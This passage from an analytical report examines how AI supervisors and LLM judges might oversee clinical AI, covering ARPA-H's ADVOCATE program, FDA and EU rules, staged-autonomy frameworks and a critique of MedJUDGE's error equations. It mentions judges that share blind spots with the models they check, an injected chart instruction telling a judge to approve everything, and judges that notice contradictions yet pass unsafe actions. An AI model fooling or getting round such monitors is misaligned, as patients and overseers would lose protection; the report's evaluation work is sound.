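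Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious harm to the tool. There were 33 hospitalisations and deaths during the trial, far too few to rule out a rare harm. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

These results apply only partly to judges that check AI systems. A clinical officer and GPT-4o have different training and are likely to make different mistakes, so each can correct the other. Two LLMs may make the same mistake, in which case the judge raises no alert. No comparable randomised trial seems to have tested a judge that checks another model during care.

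### ADVOCATE: an AI supervisor for heart care

ADVOCATE is a program of ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research. The program aims to produce an AI agent that looks after people with heart failure between appointments. The agent would answer patients' questions, call in clinicians when needed and change some prescriptions itself. A second system, the supervisory agent, would monitor it.

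The supervisor would have a role at the fourth level. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) requires it to decide whether each output or action can safely go ahead or should go to a clinician first. If the heart agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor must be able to stop the agent and switch it to a safe mode. The explicit goal is to end the need for clinicians to approve every output.

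ARPA-H has since chosen the teams:

| Job | Team |
|---|---|
| Heart agents for patients | Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc |
| Supervisory agent | Stanford University |
| Testing in health systems | Duke University and Kaiser Permanente |
| Independent evaluation | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

Stanford plans to check the heart agent's work in three stages, each using more computing power than the last. The first filters for unusual outputs, the second applies fixed rules, and the third uses an auditing agent to research the case in depth. For each claim, the system is meant to give a verdict and a reason that a person can inspect.

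Suppose the heart agent wants to raise a patient's dose of spironolactone, a heart drug that can cause dangerously high potassium. If the new dose is common, the first stage may not flag it. A rule in the second stage could stop the change if the latest potassium result is too high. If nobody has tested the patient's potassium recently, the rule may have nothing to check, and the auditing agent may be needed to notice the missing test. But if that agent reviews only cases the earlier stages flag, it might never see this one.

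This is harder because ARPA-H wants the supervisor to respond in under three seconds in year one and under one second in year two. An in-depth audit would probably take longer, so Stanford may have to reserve it for a small share of cases or delay some of the agent's actions. Updoc's design also includes a separate set of rules, written by clinicians, that checks every proposed action against approved protocols before it happens.

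ARPA-H's list of targets also has no separate limit on how many serious errors the supervisor may miss. By the end of the second year, the supervisor should be more than 95% accurate at assessing the heart agent's accuracy, and the heart agent's rate of serious errors should be below 3%. If the agent meets its target, a supervisor that approved everything would be right about serious errors more than 97% of the time. The independent evaluators will help refine the measures, so they could still add a limit on missed errors.

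ARPA-H requires developers to build and train the supervisor independently of the heart agent, partly to make it less likely to agree with the agent too readily. This helps reduce the risk of shared errors, but the two could still make the same mistakes if their underlying language models learned from much the same text.

#### What is funded and what is running

ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the $62.7 million program. This pays for development, and the supervisor is not yet deciding anything about patients' care. The original timetable runs for 39 months:

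- **Month 6:** first prototypes, ready for early testing with patients and clinicians
- **Month 9:** independent tests with synthetic patients
- **Month 21:** independent tests with human users, comparing the heart agents with cardiologists
- **Months 25 to 39:** large randomised studies in health systems

ARPA-H can drop teams after the first and second years. The developers of the heart agents must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, within 24 months of receiving their contracts. ARPA-H planned to choose the teams in June 2026, so the applications would be due around mid-2028.

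Kaiser Permanente plans shadow deployments followed by randomised trials, which could provide the kind of evidence that is missing today. Its network includes 21 medical centers and more than 260 clinics. Duke will test the agents in five health systems, including rural sites.

Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the heart agent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. In the same article, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, warns that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns.

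Even if the planned trials succeed, they might not show whether the supervisor is good enough to replace that oversight, because they compare patients who have the heart agent with patients who receive usual care. If patients with the agent do better, the reason could be that the agent rarely makes serious mistakes, not that the supervisor catches them. To find out, clinicians would need to review a random sample of the actions the supervisor approved, without knowing its verdict, and count the dangerous ones.

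## Is there really no framework for safe progression?

Several frameworks describe how medical AI could take on more responsibility in stages, so the Pittsburgh review's phrase "the absence of any framework" is too strong. But before Li and colleagues proposed MedJUDGE in April 2026, apparently nobody had stated how accurate an LLM judge in healthcare must be before it moves into a more consequential role.

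Suppose a hospital has a judge that checks discharge summaries for missing allergies and reports the results once a month. The hospital now wants the judge to hold back faulty summaries. It could put four questions to any framework:

- Does it cover an LLM judge?
- Does it name stages between the monthly report and holding summaries back?
- Does it state what evidence permits the next stage?
- Does it state when the judge must step back?

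### The frameworks compared

Some candidate frameworks come from regulators. The FDA has rules on planned updates to AI devices and on decision-support software. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, goes further but is not policy. The EU has the AI Act, and the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance in 2024 on large multimodal models, which handle images and other data as well as text.

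Researchers wrote the other frameworks. QUEST and CLEVER help people evaluate medical LLMs, and DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting early clinical tests. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) proposes evaluating medical AI in phases like those of a drug trial. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing AI the way states license clinicians. *ClinGuard* (2026) sets levels of autonomy for software that coordinates care, and *HAIF* (2026) does so for teams of people and AI in any field.

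| Framework | LLM judge covered? | Stages? | Evidence for the next stage? | Rule for stepping back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | If the judge is a device | No | For updates, not for a new role | A failed update is not released |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Sometimes, by exempting it | No | No | No |
| FDA discussion paper | Yes, as a grader of tests | Yes | Types of test, no pass marks | Monitoring, details open |
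| EU AI Act | If it is a high-risk system | No | Duties before sale, no pass marks | Yes, in general terms |
| WHO guidance | Not specifically | Stages of supply | No | Audits, no set trigger |
| QUEST and CLEVER | No, the evaluators are people | No | No | No |
| DECIDE-AI | Not specifically | One, early clinical testing | No | No |
| Park and colleagues | Not specifically | Yes | Types of study | Monitoring |
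| Bressman and colleagues | No | Yes | Tests and supervised practice | Continuing supervision |
| *ClinGuard* | Not specifically | Yes | Decided per task and unit | Yes, automatic |
| *HAIF* | Not specifically | Yes | A record of good performance | Yes, with explicit triggers |
| Li and colleagues, Florida | Yes | In outline | Types of study | Monitoring and revalidation |

If the Pittsburgh team means that nobody has set out stages for the progress of medical AI, the claim is wrong. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* lists five stage-based frameworks from 2019 to 2022, each with three to seven phases. *Artificial intelligence under scrutiny* describes a four-phase framework from 2023, by a group that the WHO and the International Telecommunication Union set up. According to *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research*, South Korean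 guidance has six stages, four of which correspond to the phases of drug trials.

If the claim is only that none of these frameworks was written for LLM judges, it was nearly correct when the review appeared. The later Florida review recommends an order of steps but doesn't set a threshold for passing any of them.

LLM judges had no numerical criteria for progressing beyond evaluation roles, but the FDA had already authorised another kind of medical AI in 2018 after a trial with preset accuracy thresholds.

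The general frameworks leave out judges, but a rule that works for other software can fail for a judge. A hospital might reasonably require 95% agreement with clinicians before a system moves up a stage, but when dangerous errors are rare, a judge that flags nothing can meet that standard. General frameworks also aren't designed to test whether the judge and the model it checks make the same mistakes.

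Li and colleagues support their claim by pointing out, correctly, that MedHELM and QUEST do not cover continuous validation during live care. But both are evaluation tools, so their limits are little evidence of what others had written on progression. Li and colleagues' own proposal also relies on an existing framework, since it models its highest risk tier on FDA oversight of software devices.

### The FDA's current rules

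The FDA's authority depends on what a product is for. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, quotes the agency's principle that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), for example, the software can't analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations themselves so that they don't rely primarily on it.

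A judge that shows a doctor the message "the penicillin allergy is missing, see the note of 3 March" may well qualify for the exemption, because the doctor can check the note. It probably would not qualify if it only scored the summary 2 out of 5 without giving a reason. The exemption doesn't cover software for patients, so a judge that checks a chatbot's advice to patients could be part of a medical device.

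The guidance determines whether the FDA reviews a product, but doesn't set out when a product is ready for more responsibility. If the allergy judge is exempt, the hospital can move it from monthly reports to live warnings without the judge having to meet any FDA accuracy standard.

In January 2026 the FDA also narrowed its oversight. It revised its guidance to ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A day later, it withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Deregulation on the Menu* (2026). This left developers with less written advice on evidence than they had in 2025.

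Predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer get advance approval for specified updates to a device, come closer to a gate. If the allergy judge were a device, its manufacturer could plan to retrain it on notes from new hospitals, test each new version on 500 summaries, and release that version only if it still caught 95% of missing allergies. The FDA would review the plan once, and updates that followed it would need no new application.

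But the updates must stay within the device's intended use. The plan could cover improvements to a judge that warns doctors, but it generally could not cover a change that lets the judge release summaries without them. The plan can therefore set a numerical standard for staying in a role but not for moving to the next one.

Manufacturers choose whether to submit these plans, and FDA guidance isn't binding, so Li and colleagues overstate the guidance on the plans when they write that it "mandates" ongoing evaluation of adaptive AI. But the FDA can impose binding conditions on a particular type of device. For example, it requires manufacturers of software that predicts sepsis to develop and carry out a plan for managing performance after release, as RAPS's *Generative AI FDA adcomm makes recommendations* describes. It could do the same for clinical judges if a company submitted one.

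### Europe and the WHO

The EU AI Act classifies medical AI as high-risk mainly when it is a device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. It also classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk. An LLM that grades old summaries for a quality report would normally fall outside the category. The Pittsburgh review describes the category too broadly, as covering medical AI and LLMs in general.

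The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. They must declare that level in the instructions, but the Act doesn't set a minimum. If a system doesn't comply, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. A hospital must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. These are duties to step back, but someone still has to decide how many missed allergies would trigger them.

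The Act originally applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. Under either date, the duties do not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026, so they can't have given hospitals much practical direction.

The WHO's guidance groups its recommendations by stage in the supply chain, with separate advice for those who develop a model, those who build services on it, and those who use the services in healthcare. A hospital could follow all the advice for its stage and still not know when to let a judge hold back a summary. The WHO does recommend independent audits after large-scale release and warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Both are relevant to a judge whose approval might make a doctor read less carefully.

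### Evaluation and reporting frameworks

QUEST is based on a review of 142 studies in which people evaluated healthcare LLMs. It covers the quality of information, reasoning, style, safety and trust, and includes guidance on recruiting evaluators and analysing their scores. In CLEVER, physicians compare answers from different models without knowing which model wrote each one. Both could help a hospital collect the human judgments needed to validate an LLM judge, but they don't help the hospital decide what to do with the validation result.

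Researchers don't necessarily use a framework once it is published. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies up to July 2025 and found that human evaluation was still insufficiently standardised. Most panels had five members or fewer, and many teams wrote their own rubrics. QUEST dates only from 2024, so many of these teams could not have used it. Still, a hospital that compares an LLM judge with "human evaluation" is often comparing it with a small panel using a rubric written by the study team.

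DECIDE-AI covers the first small tests of decision-support systems in real care, which come after laboratory tests and before large trials. Its checklist of items for researchers to report includes errors, harms and how clinicians used the system. A team could report every item properly and still have a dangerous judge. The report would make the danger easier for others to see, but the checklist doesn't determine whether the judge should advance.

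*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, finds a similar gap for older kinds of medical AI. Some frameworks explain how to monitor a system and others how to run a trial, but none specifies what change in performance should lead from monitoring to a trial. If the allergy judge's sensitivity fell from 92% to 87%, there would be no written rule for whether to investigate, run a new trial or switch it off.

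### Proposals that raise autonomy in steps

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a general proposal for AI agents, makes the same point about autonomy scales, which describe the levels but not the conditions for moving between them. The proposal tracks each skill separately. An agent starts by observing, and a person must authorise its first active level. Each later promotion requires both evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human decision. Demotion is automatic when quality drops.

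Tracking skills separately would suit LLM judges because their accuracy varies widely between tasks. The allergy judge might qualify to hold back summaries that omit an allergy while still being limited to commenting on whether a diagnosis is well reasoned.

*HAIF* has the clearest rules for demoting a system. A system drops to a lower level immediately after a critical error, or if its error rate stays above a threshold for two consecutive review cycles. It also drops if the team no longer has enough people to check its work. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval, whereas promotion is deliberately slow. The staffing condition is especially useful for hospitals, because a judge that was safe when two nurses reviewed its alarms may not be safe when no one does.

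These triggers work only if somebody finds the errors. When a judge misses a penicillin allergy, nobody is alerted, so its recorded error rate stays low unless clinicians regularly check a sample of the summaries it passed. *HAIF* requires teams to set and document how much output they check. For teams with enough data, it recommends statistical quality control, the methods factories use to decide how many items to inspect.

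*ClinGuard* applies similar ideas to tasks such as finding a patient a place in a nursing facility. At level 0 the software only drafts actions, at level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 the software can carry out certain low-risk administrative tasks alone. A monitoring component automatically lowers the level after near-misses, delays, unfair results or unusual patterns of agreement, which could indicate that staff have begun to approve everything without reading it. But *ClinGuard* limits independent action to low-risk administration, so it doesn't explain how to progress to the clinical decisions that are hardest to hand over.

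*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) does deal with clinical decisions. Its first level lets the AI flag discrepancies, and its second lets it propose alternatives once there is "sufficient confirmation of reliability". A hospital would still have to decide what counts as sufficient.

Some staged proposals do not make it easier to return AI to an earlier stage than to advance it. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a draft law that the advocacy group offers to US states, has separate licenses for informational and autonomous AI. A state board would oversee the licenses but would need a two-thirds majority for any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market. A minority of the board could therefore block a restriction after a series of errors.

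### Licensing, and the FDA's version of it

Licensing is the most developed of the staged approaches. Bressman and colleagues argue that device rules work for narrow tools but fit poorly with general-purpose LLMs. Penn LDI, Bressman's institute, adds that one company may build a model, a second adapt it and a third extend it, with nobody clearly accountable for the result. Dattani (2025) explains in *From Software to Practitioner* that, under the proposal, AI would first earn a core license and then go through an "AI residency" with minimum thresholds and continuing supervision.

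Others have since made similar proposals. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, reports on one by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard that includes supervised practice and regular reassessment. Patel's employer would benefit from rules that suit its products, though that doesn't make the idea wrong. Hodges (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, summarises another, for agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case.

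An LLM judge examines the work of others, so accrediting examiners might be a closer comparison than licensing doctors. Medical schools don't assume that every good doctor can grade an exam fairly, and a model that answers medical questions well may still miss what another model's answer left out.

The FDA's discussion paper turns the analogy into a fairly detailed testing plan. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* compares the first part, benchmarking, to board exams and the second, "clinical confirmation", to supervised practice.

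#### Placing a system on the risk grid

The FDA would start by assessing how independently each function acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. From least to most independent, the four levels are giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. According to Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the resulting grid, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though both only give information.

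The allergy judge's place in this grid would change as its role grew. Warning a doctor would count as providing information, or perhaps as directing action. Releasing summaries without a clinician would count as autonomous action. A missed penicillin allergy could cause severe harm in both cases. The FDA also considers whether the user can check the output, so the same mistake counts as riskier when it reaches a patient.

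#### Exams, then supervised practice

Benchmarking covers up to ten elements, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended task, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well across patient groups. Too much caution can also count as a failure. A system that sent every patient to the emergency department would score badly, and by the same logic so would a judge that withheld every summary.

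The FDA then lists five ways to confirm performance in practice, in rising order of rigor. For the allergy judge, they could work like this:

1. *Retrospective evaluation:* the judge checks last year's summaries, for which clinicians have already identified the missing allergies.
2. *Shadow deployment:* it checks today's summaries, but nobody treating the patients sees its verdicts.
3. *Standardised patients:* trained actors hold conversations with the system. This is of little use for a judge of documents but would suit one that monitors a chatbot.
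4. *Clinician adjudication:* clinicians assess the judge's verdicts on real cases, with or without knowing their source.
5. *A prospective study:* some wards use the judge and others don't, and researchers compare how often patients are prescribed drugs they are allergic to.

Not every device would need the fifth. The FDA also suggests several standards of comparison, such as a clinical panel's consensus or a median clinician's performance. The choice matters a lot for LLM judges. A judge that contradicts physicians even where they all agree would do badly against a panel's consensus but might still match the median clinician on average.

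According to the law firm WSGR, the agency asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be no care at all. It also notes that it may be better to test the clinician and the AI together. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult showed why, since most of the tool's red alerts were sound but clinicians often didn't follow them fully.

#### Judges in the FDA's plan

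The discussion paper mentions LLM judges in two places. The FDA wants the experts who grade a device's answers to be independent of both the company that submits it and the developer of the underlying model, and says these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM." Innolitics, a consultancy, takes this to mean that the FDA would accept an independent and qualified LLM judge. This is plausible, but Innolitics sells this kind of testing and has lobbied for it since 2024, when it proposed having engineers and radiologists audit an LLM grader against acceptance rates above 95%.

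The other place is monitoring after release. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples, or track changes in performance. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring and, if so, how to evaluate those agents.

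That question is good evidence for the narrow version of the Pittsburgh claim, because it shows that in August 2026 the FDA, the main US regulator, was still asking the public how to evaluate a system that supervises medical AI. Innolitics is enthusiastic about gathering more of the evidence after release, because a study before release tests only one version of a product. But monitoring that relies on LLM judges could miss the same errors as the device it monitors, so the independent clinicians' samples would matter more if the FDA asked for less evidence before release.

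#### What the paper leaves open

The FDA wants developers to set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, but its discussion paper gives no passing thresholds. It also doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the risk grid requires or which functions count as devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. A hospital could use the five kinds of test now, but it would have to set its own thresholds.

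The paper is also not a rule or even draft guidance, according to the FDA, which leaves open whether it has the legal authority for this approach. The paper had drawn more than 500 responses by the time RAPS's *GenAI* reported on them. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that do a doctor's work, which states normally license. ARPA-H also wants to develop a regulatory framework with the FDA through ADVOCATE, while Utah has begun its own experiment.

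Formal policy could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance later. But the first change control plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them, so the FDA can settle criteria for a single product long before it publishes general ones.

### The eye-screening precedent

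The FDA had already done so for an AI system that works without a doctor. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides, without needing a clinician to interpret the photographs, whether the patient should see an eye specialist or be screened again in a year.

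*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten practices. It compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading center, which had more detailed photographs and scans of the retina. The analysis covered 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild disease.

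| Measure | Preset threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly cleared. Both results exceeded their thresholds, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the true sensitivity could be lower than that. The software missed about one in eight cases of the disease.

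The Mayo Clinic's judge would also meet these thresholds, with a sensitivity of 90.2% and a specificity of 94.6%. But the thresholds made sense for eye screening because retinopathy tends to develop slowly, and a patient whom the software wrongly clears should be screened again a year later. If a judge misses a penicillin allergy, the patient may get the drug the same afternoon.

The task was also easier to judge. The software always received the same kind of photographs and gave one of two answers about one disease. Specialists had an established scale for grading the disease, and the reading center could apply it without seeing the software's result. A judge of discharge summaries, by contrast, has to consider thousands of possible omissions, and experts may disagree about which matter.

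Finding enough cases was also easier, because nearly a quarter of the people in the analysis had the disease. Dangerous errors in summaries are probably much rarer, so a comparable trial of a judge would need far more summaries.

The precedent is most useful for judges that answer a narrow question, such as whether a summary names every drug allergy in the chart. Two pharmacists could independently check that yes-or-no answer. A company could propose thresholds for that question, run a trial and ask the FDA to authorise the judge, without waiting for a general framework. The same process would be much harder for a judge that decides whether a summary is good.

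### Judges used only in training

Device rules normally don't apply to a judge that only helps to train another model, because no doctor or patient uses it and nobody sells it to diagnose or treat anyone. This would remain the case under the FDA's discussion paper. As WSGR explains, the agency would assess the finished device as people will use it, not the underlying model alone. A judge used to train that model is one step further removed from the device. The EU AI Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market.

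This is reasonable because developers try many judges, rubrics and model versions, most of which never reach a patient. If a regulator had to approve each one, research would slow greatly for little benefit, as long as tests of the finished product catch whatever went wrong in training.

That condition may not hold. If the judge used in training rewarded a model for writing "review allergies before prescribing" instead of naming penicillin, a judge with the same weakness would also pass the finished product. The FDA's independence rule for graders might not prevent this, because a company could train its model with another AI developer's judge and an outside laboratory could then grade the model with the same judge. The laboratory would be independent of the company, but its test would still reward the habits the model learned in training.

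Many models that learn from judges will also never face such a test, because the products that use them are not devices. For example, Innolitics thinks tools for writing clinical notes may fall outside the FDA's plan.

The FDA's idea of a confidential "master file" for foundation models could help the agency see which LLM judges were used in training. A model's developer would give the FDA information that device companies could then refer to in their applications. According to the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA's list of this information includes the origin of the training data and known failures in healthcare, but Innolitics's account does not mention judges or rubrics. Adding them would let reviewers check whether the judge that evaluated a device had also been used to train it. However, the file would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose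 this information.

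## What would MedJUDGE require, and do its thresholds hold?

Unlike the other frameworks, MedJUDGE provides a list of tests written for LLM judges in healthcare, with numerical limits for several of them. But its central limit, on the error rate of the whole system, is not yet a reliable way to decide which judges to accept. Based on published figures, a judge that missed four of nine tenfold drug overdoses could pass, while one that caught all nine could fail.

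### Tiers, pillars and the rule for moving up

Li and colleagues at Pittsburgh sort the uses of a judge by the harm that a wrong verdict could do:

- **Tier A (low risk):** the verdict has no direct effect on patients. An example is grading answers to research questions.
- **Tier B (moderate risk):** the verdict may affect care indirectly, and a person must check it before anyone acts on it. An example is assessing record summaries that a clinician will then review.
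- **Tier C (high risk):** the verdict directly informs decisions about care, as in triage or medication alerts.

Li and colleagues group the requirements into three pillars. Validity concerns whether the judge measures what it is supposed to, safety concerns its mistakes, and accountability concerns the people and records used to oversee it.

| Pillar | Requirement | Tier A | Tier B | Tier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
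| Validity | Model family | Preferably not the judged system's | Test with a different family | Panel from several families |
| Safety | Order, format and length tests | Pass all three | Pass all three | Pass all three |
| Safety | Five further bias tests | Where feasible | Critical ones before deployment | All five, plus an outside audit |
| Safety | Error calculation | Document if there are several judges | Calculate | Calculate the worst case |
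| Safety | Deliberate attacks | Not required | Hidden instructions in the text | Full range of attacks |
| Accountability | Expert validation | One site | Specialists from several sites | Several institutions, with replication |
| Accountability | Monitoring | Record versions and dates | Recalibrate every quarter | Continuous |
| Accountability | Documents | Short description of the model | Full validation evidence | Audit trail and contact with the FDA |

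A hospital should begin with tier A uses and move up only after it has met every requirement at its current tier. It must then meet the next tier's stricter requirements before using the judge there.

This rule for progression leaves out many of the steps between evaluation and autonomous decisions. A judge that warns a doctor about an overdose and one that cancels the prescription itself both belong in tier C, so there is no gate between them. No tier includes an example of a judge that trains another model. Yet Li and colleagues said that no framework existed for these two steps, training and autonomous decisions.

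### The numerical gates

At every tier, a judge must first pass three tests. Reordering the material should change its scores by less than 5%, and so should switching to a different scoring scale, once the hospital has converted the scores to a common one. Among texts of controlled quality, the correlation between length and score should be below 0.2, which means length explains less than 4% of the variation in scores (0.2² = 0.04). The hospital should not deploy a judge that fails any of these tests. A borderline result, such as a 4–6% change in scores, calls for investigation.

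The 5% limit needs a clearer definition. Li and colleagues call it "score variance", which could mean the average change in points, the share of verdicts that change, or statistical variance. If it means the share of verdicts that change, a judge could fail through ordinary randomness. In Ghafouri's *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), six judges reassessed a tenth of their cases with nothing changed and gave the same verdict 93.4% of the time, so 6.6% of verdicts changed. A hospital could run the judge several times and take the median, but it would need to know whether the limit applies to one run or to the median.

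For expert validation, MedJUDGE requires the hospital to add experts until one more changes the agreement statistic, such as kappa, by less than about 0.05. This is a sensible way to find how many experts a stable estimate needs, but it sets no minimum level of agreement, so a judge with a stable kappa of 0.3 would meet this requirement.

After deployment, the hospital regularly runs the judge on a fixed set of cases with known answers, and a shift of more than 5% from its original performance raises an alert. The hospital also holds a formal review if clinicians override the judge too often, with a suggested threshold of 15%. Neither the alert nor the review automatically returns the judge to a lower tier.

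The remaining gate requires the probability that the whole system gives a wrong result to be below 0.30 in tier A, 0.10 in tier B and 0.05 in tier C. A tier C system over the limit needs a redesign.

### A medication-safety judge in tier C

Suppose an AI agent drafts discharge prescriptions from the patient's chart, and a judge checks each drug and dose and warns the doctor about problems. Li and colleagues list medication alerts that directly inform prescribing as an example of tier C.

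The hospital would first choose the judge's format. For complex, safety-critical work, including medication safety review, MedJUDGE recommends dividing the task among several agents. One could check allergies, another doses and a third kidney function. The main evidence for this advice comes from a multi-agent system that conducts psychiatric interviews, a very different task from checking prescriptions. Two psychologists validated that system, which had a high intraclass correlation (0.87). The hospital would also need models from several families. A family is a group of models from one developer with shared training data, such as the GPT models.

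After the order, format and length tests, the hospital would test five further areas:

- *Demographic bias:* give the judge the same prescription for patients who differ only in race, gender or income.
- *Severity:* plant known errors, from trivial to lethal, and check that the judge distinguishes them.
- *Self-preference:* attribute the same prescription to different models.
- *Stability over time:* repeat the tests after a model update or a change in dosing guidelines.
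- *Specialty:* test the judge separately in, for example, cardiology and paediatrics.

An outside auditor would then review the methods. Li and colleagues give no pass mark for any of these five tests. They say that an untested critical area blocks deployment, but they don't say which test results would block it.

The severity test would be particularly useful because a judge can detect an error without treating it as a reason to flag the action. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had wrongly passed an action as safe. In nine, the judge had identified a contradiction between a reported value and the patient's record but passed the action anyway.

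The hospital would then do the error calculation and test the judge against deliberate attacks, such as an instruction in the chart to approve everything. Li and colleagues cite success rates of 90.8–98.9% for attacks on general-purpose judges. They list attack tests for tiers B and C in their matrix but call them optional in the text. The hospital would also need subspecialists at several institutions, separate groups of experts for development and validation, a prospective test in real care, and a way for doctors to override the judge.

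No requirement in the matrix covers what the judge can see, although Li and colleagues criticise earlier studies for neglecting patient context. Ghafouri's results suggest this is a serious gap. The judges assessed an AI agent that looked up results and placed orders in a simulated patient-record system. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Showing them the agent's actions helped, and adding the data that the record system returned brought a similar further improvement. Adding the agent's reasoning made them worse at noticing misreported values.

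MedJUDGE's 15% override trigger would be hard to apply to Ghafouri's best judge. Doctors who responded perfectly would override only the false warnings, but these would make up 75% of all warnings if 1% of the agent's actions contained an error, and 37% if 5% did. Both rates are far above the trigger. But if the hospital counted every verdict, including the approvals that nobody sees, the override rate would be about 3%, too low to trigger a review. MedJUDGE doesn't specify which count to use. The override rate also depends on the doctors. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinicians ignored 23% of the red alerts that experts reviewed, although the experts considered most of the alerts sound.

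### The four error equations

Li and colleagues estimate system error from three numbers: *p*, the chance that one judge gives a wrong verdict; *k*, the number of judges; and *r*, the correlation between the judges' errors. In their example, three GPT-4 judges assess a discharge summary, one for factual accuracy, one for medication safety and one for clarity. Li and colleagues set *p* at 0.15 and *r* at 0.6.

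Equation 1 gives the chance that at least one of the judges is wrong if their errors are independent:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ = 1 − 0.85³ = 0.39

So about four in ten summaries would receive at least one wrong verdict. Equation 2 adjusts this for correlation:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ × [1 + *r* × *k*(*k* − 1)/2 × *p*/(1 − *p*)] = 1 − 0.614 × 1.318 = 0.19

In Li and colleagues' equation, correlation roughly halves the error, although they write that it increases the error. The equation is right about the direction. Across 100 summaries, three judges that each have a 15% error rate give 45 wrong verdicts. These fall on about 39 summaries if the errors are independent, and on fewer if the errors are correlated, because the judges then tend to be wrong about the same summaries.

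Under MedJUDGE, hospitals would compare the output of these equations with the limit for their tier. The equations give 0.39 for three independent judges, which exceeds tier A's limit of 0.30, but 0.19 for three closely related judges, which meets it. A hospital could therefore meet the limit more easily by ignoring the advice to use different model families.

Equation 2 is also unreliable at such a high correlation. With these numbers, the approximation it uses gives a probability of about −3% that exactly one judge is wrong, which is impossible.

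The other two equations apply when three judges answer the same question and the majority decides. Equation 3 assumes independent errors:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.057 + 0.003 = 0.061 (the unrounded terms add up to 0.06075)

Li and colleagues print 0.057, which leaves out the case in which all three judges are wrong. Equation 4 then moves the result towards the error rate of a single judge, in proportion to the correlation:

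0.061 + *r* × (*p* − 0.061) = 0.061 + 0.6 × 0.089 = 0.114

This matches the published figure, so the slip in Equation 3 did not carry over. Three judges would cut the error rate by about a quarter, from 15% to 11.4%, but would need three times as much computation.

### When every judge misses the overdose

If three judges all check a prescription for the same overdose and any one of them can flag it, the patient is at risk when all three miss it. None of the four equations gives the probability that all three will miss it. MedJUDGE's audit calls for hospitals to identify situations in which all the judges fail together, such as rare diseases, but not to calculate how likely that is.

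Suppose each judge misses 15% of overdoses. If the misses are independent, all three judges miss 0.15³, or 0.3%. To include correlation, a *beta-binomial model* assumes that some overdoses are harder to spot than others, and that the judges err independently once the difficulty of the case is fixed. With θ = *r*/(1 − *r*), the chance that all three miss is

*p*(*p* + θ)(*p* + 2θ) / [(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)]

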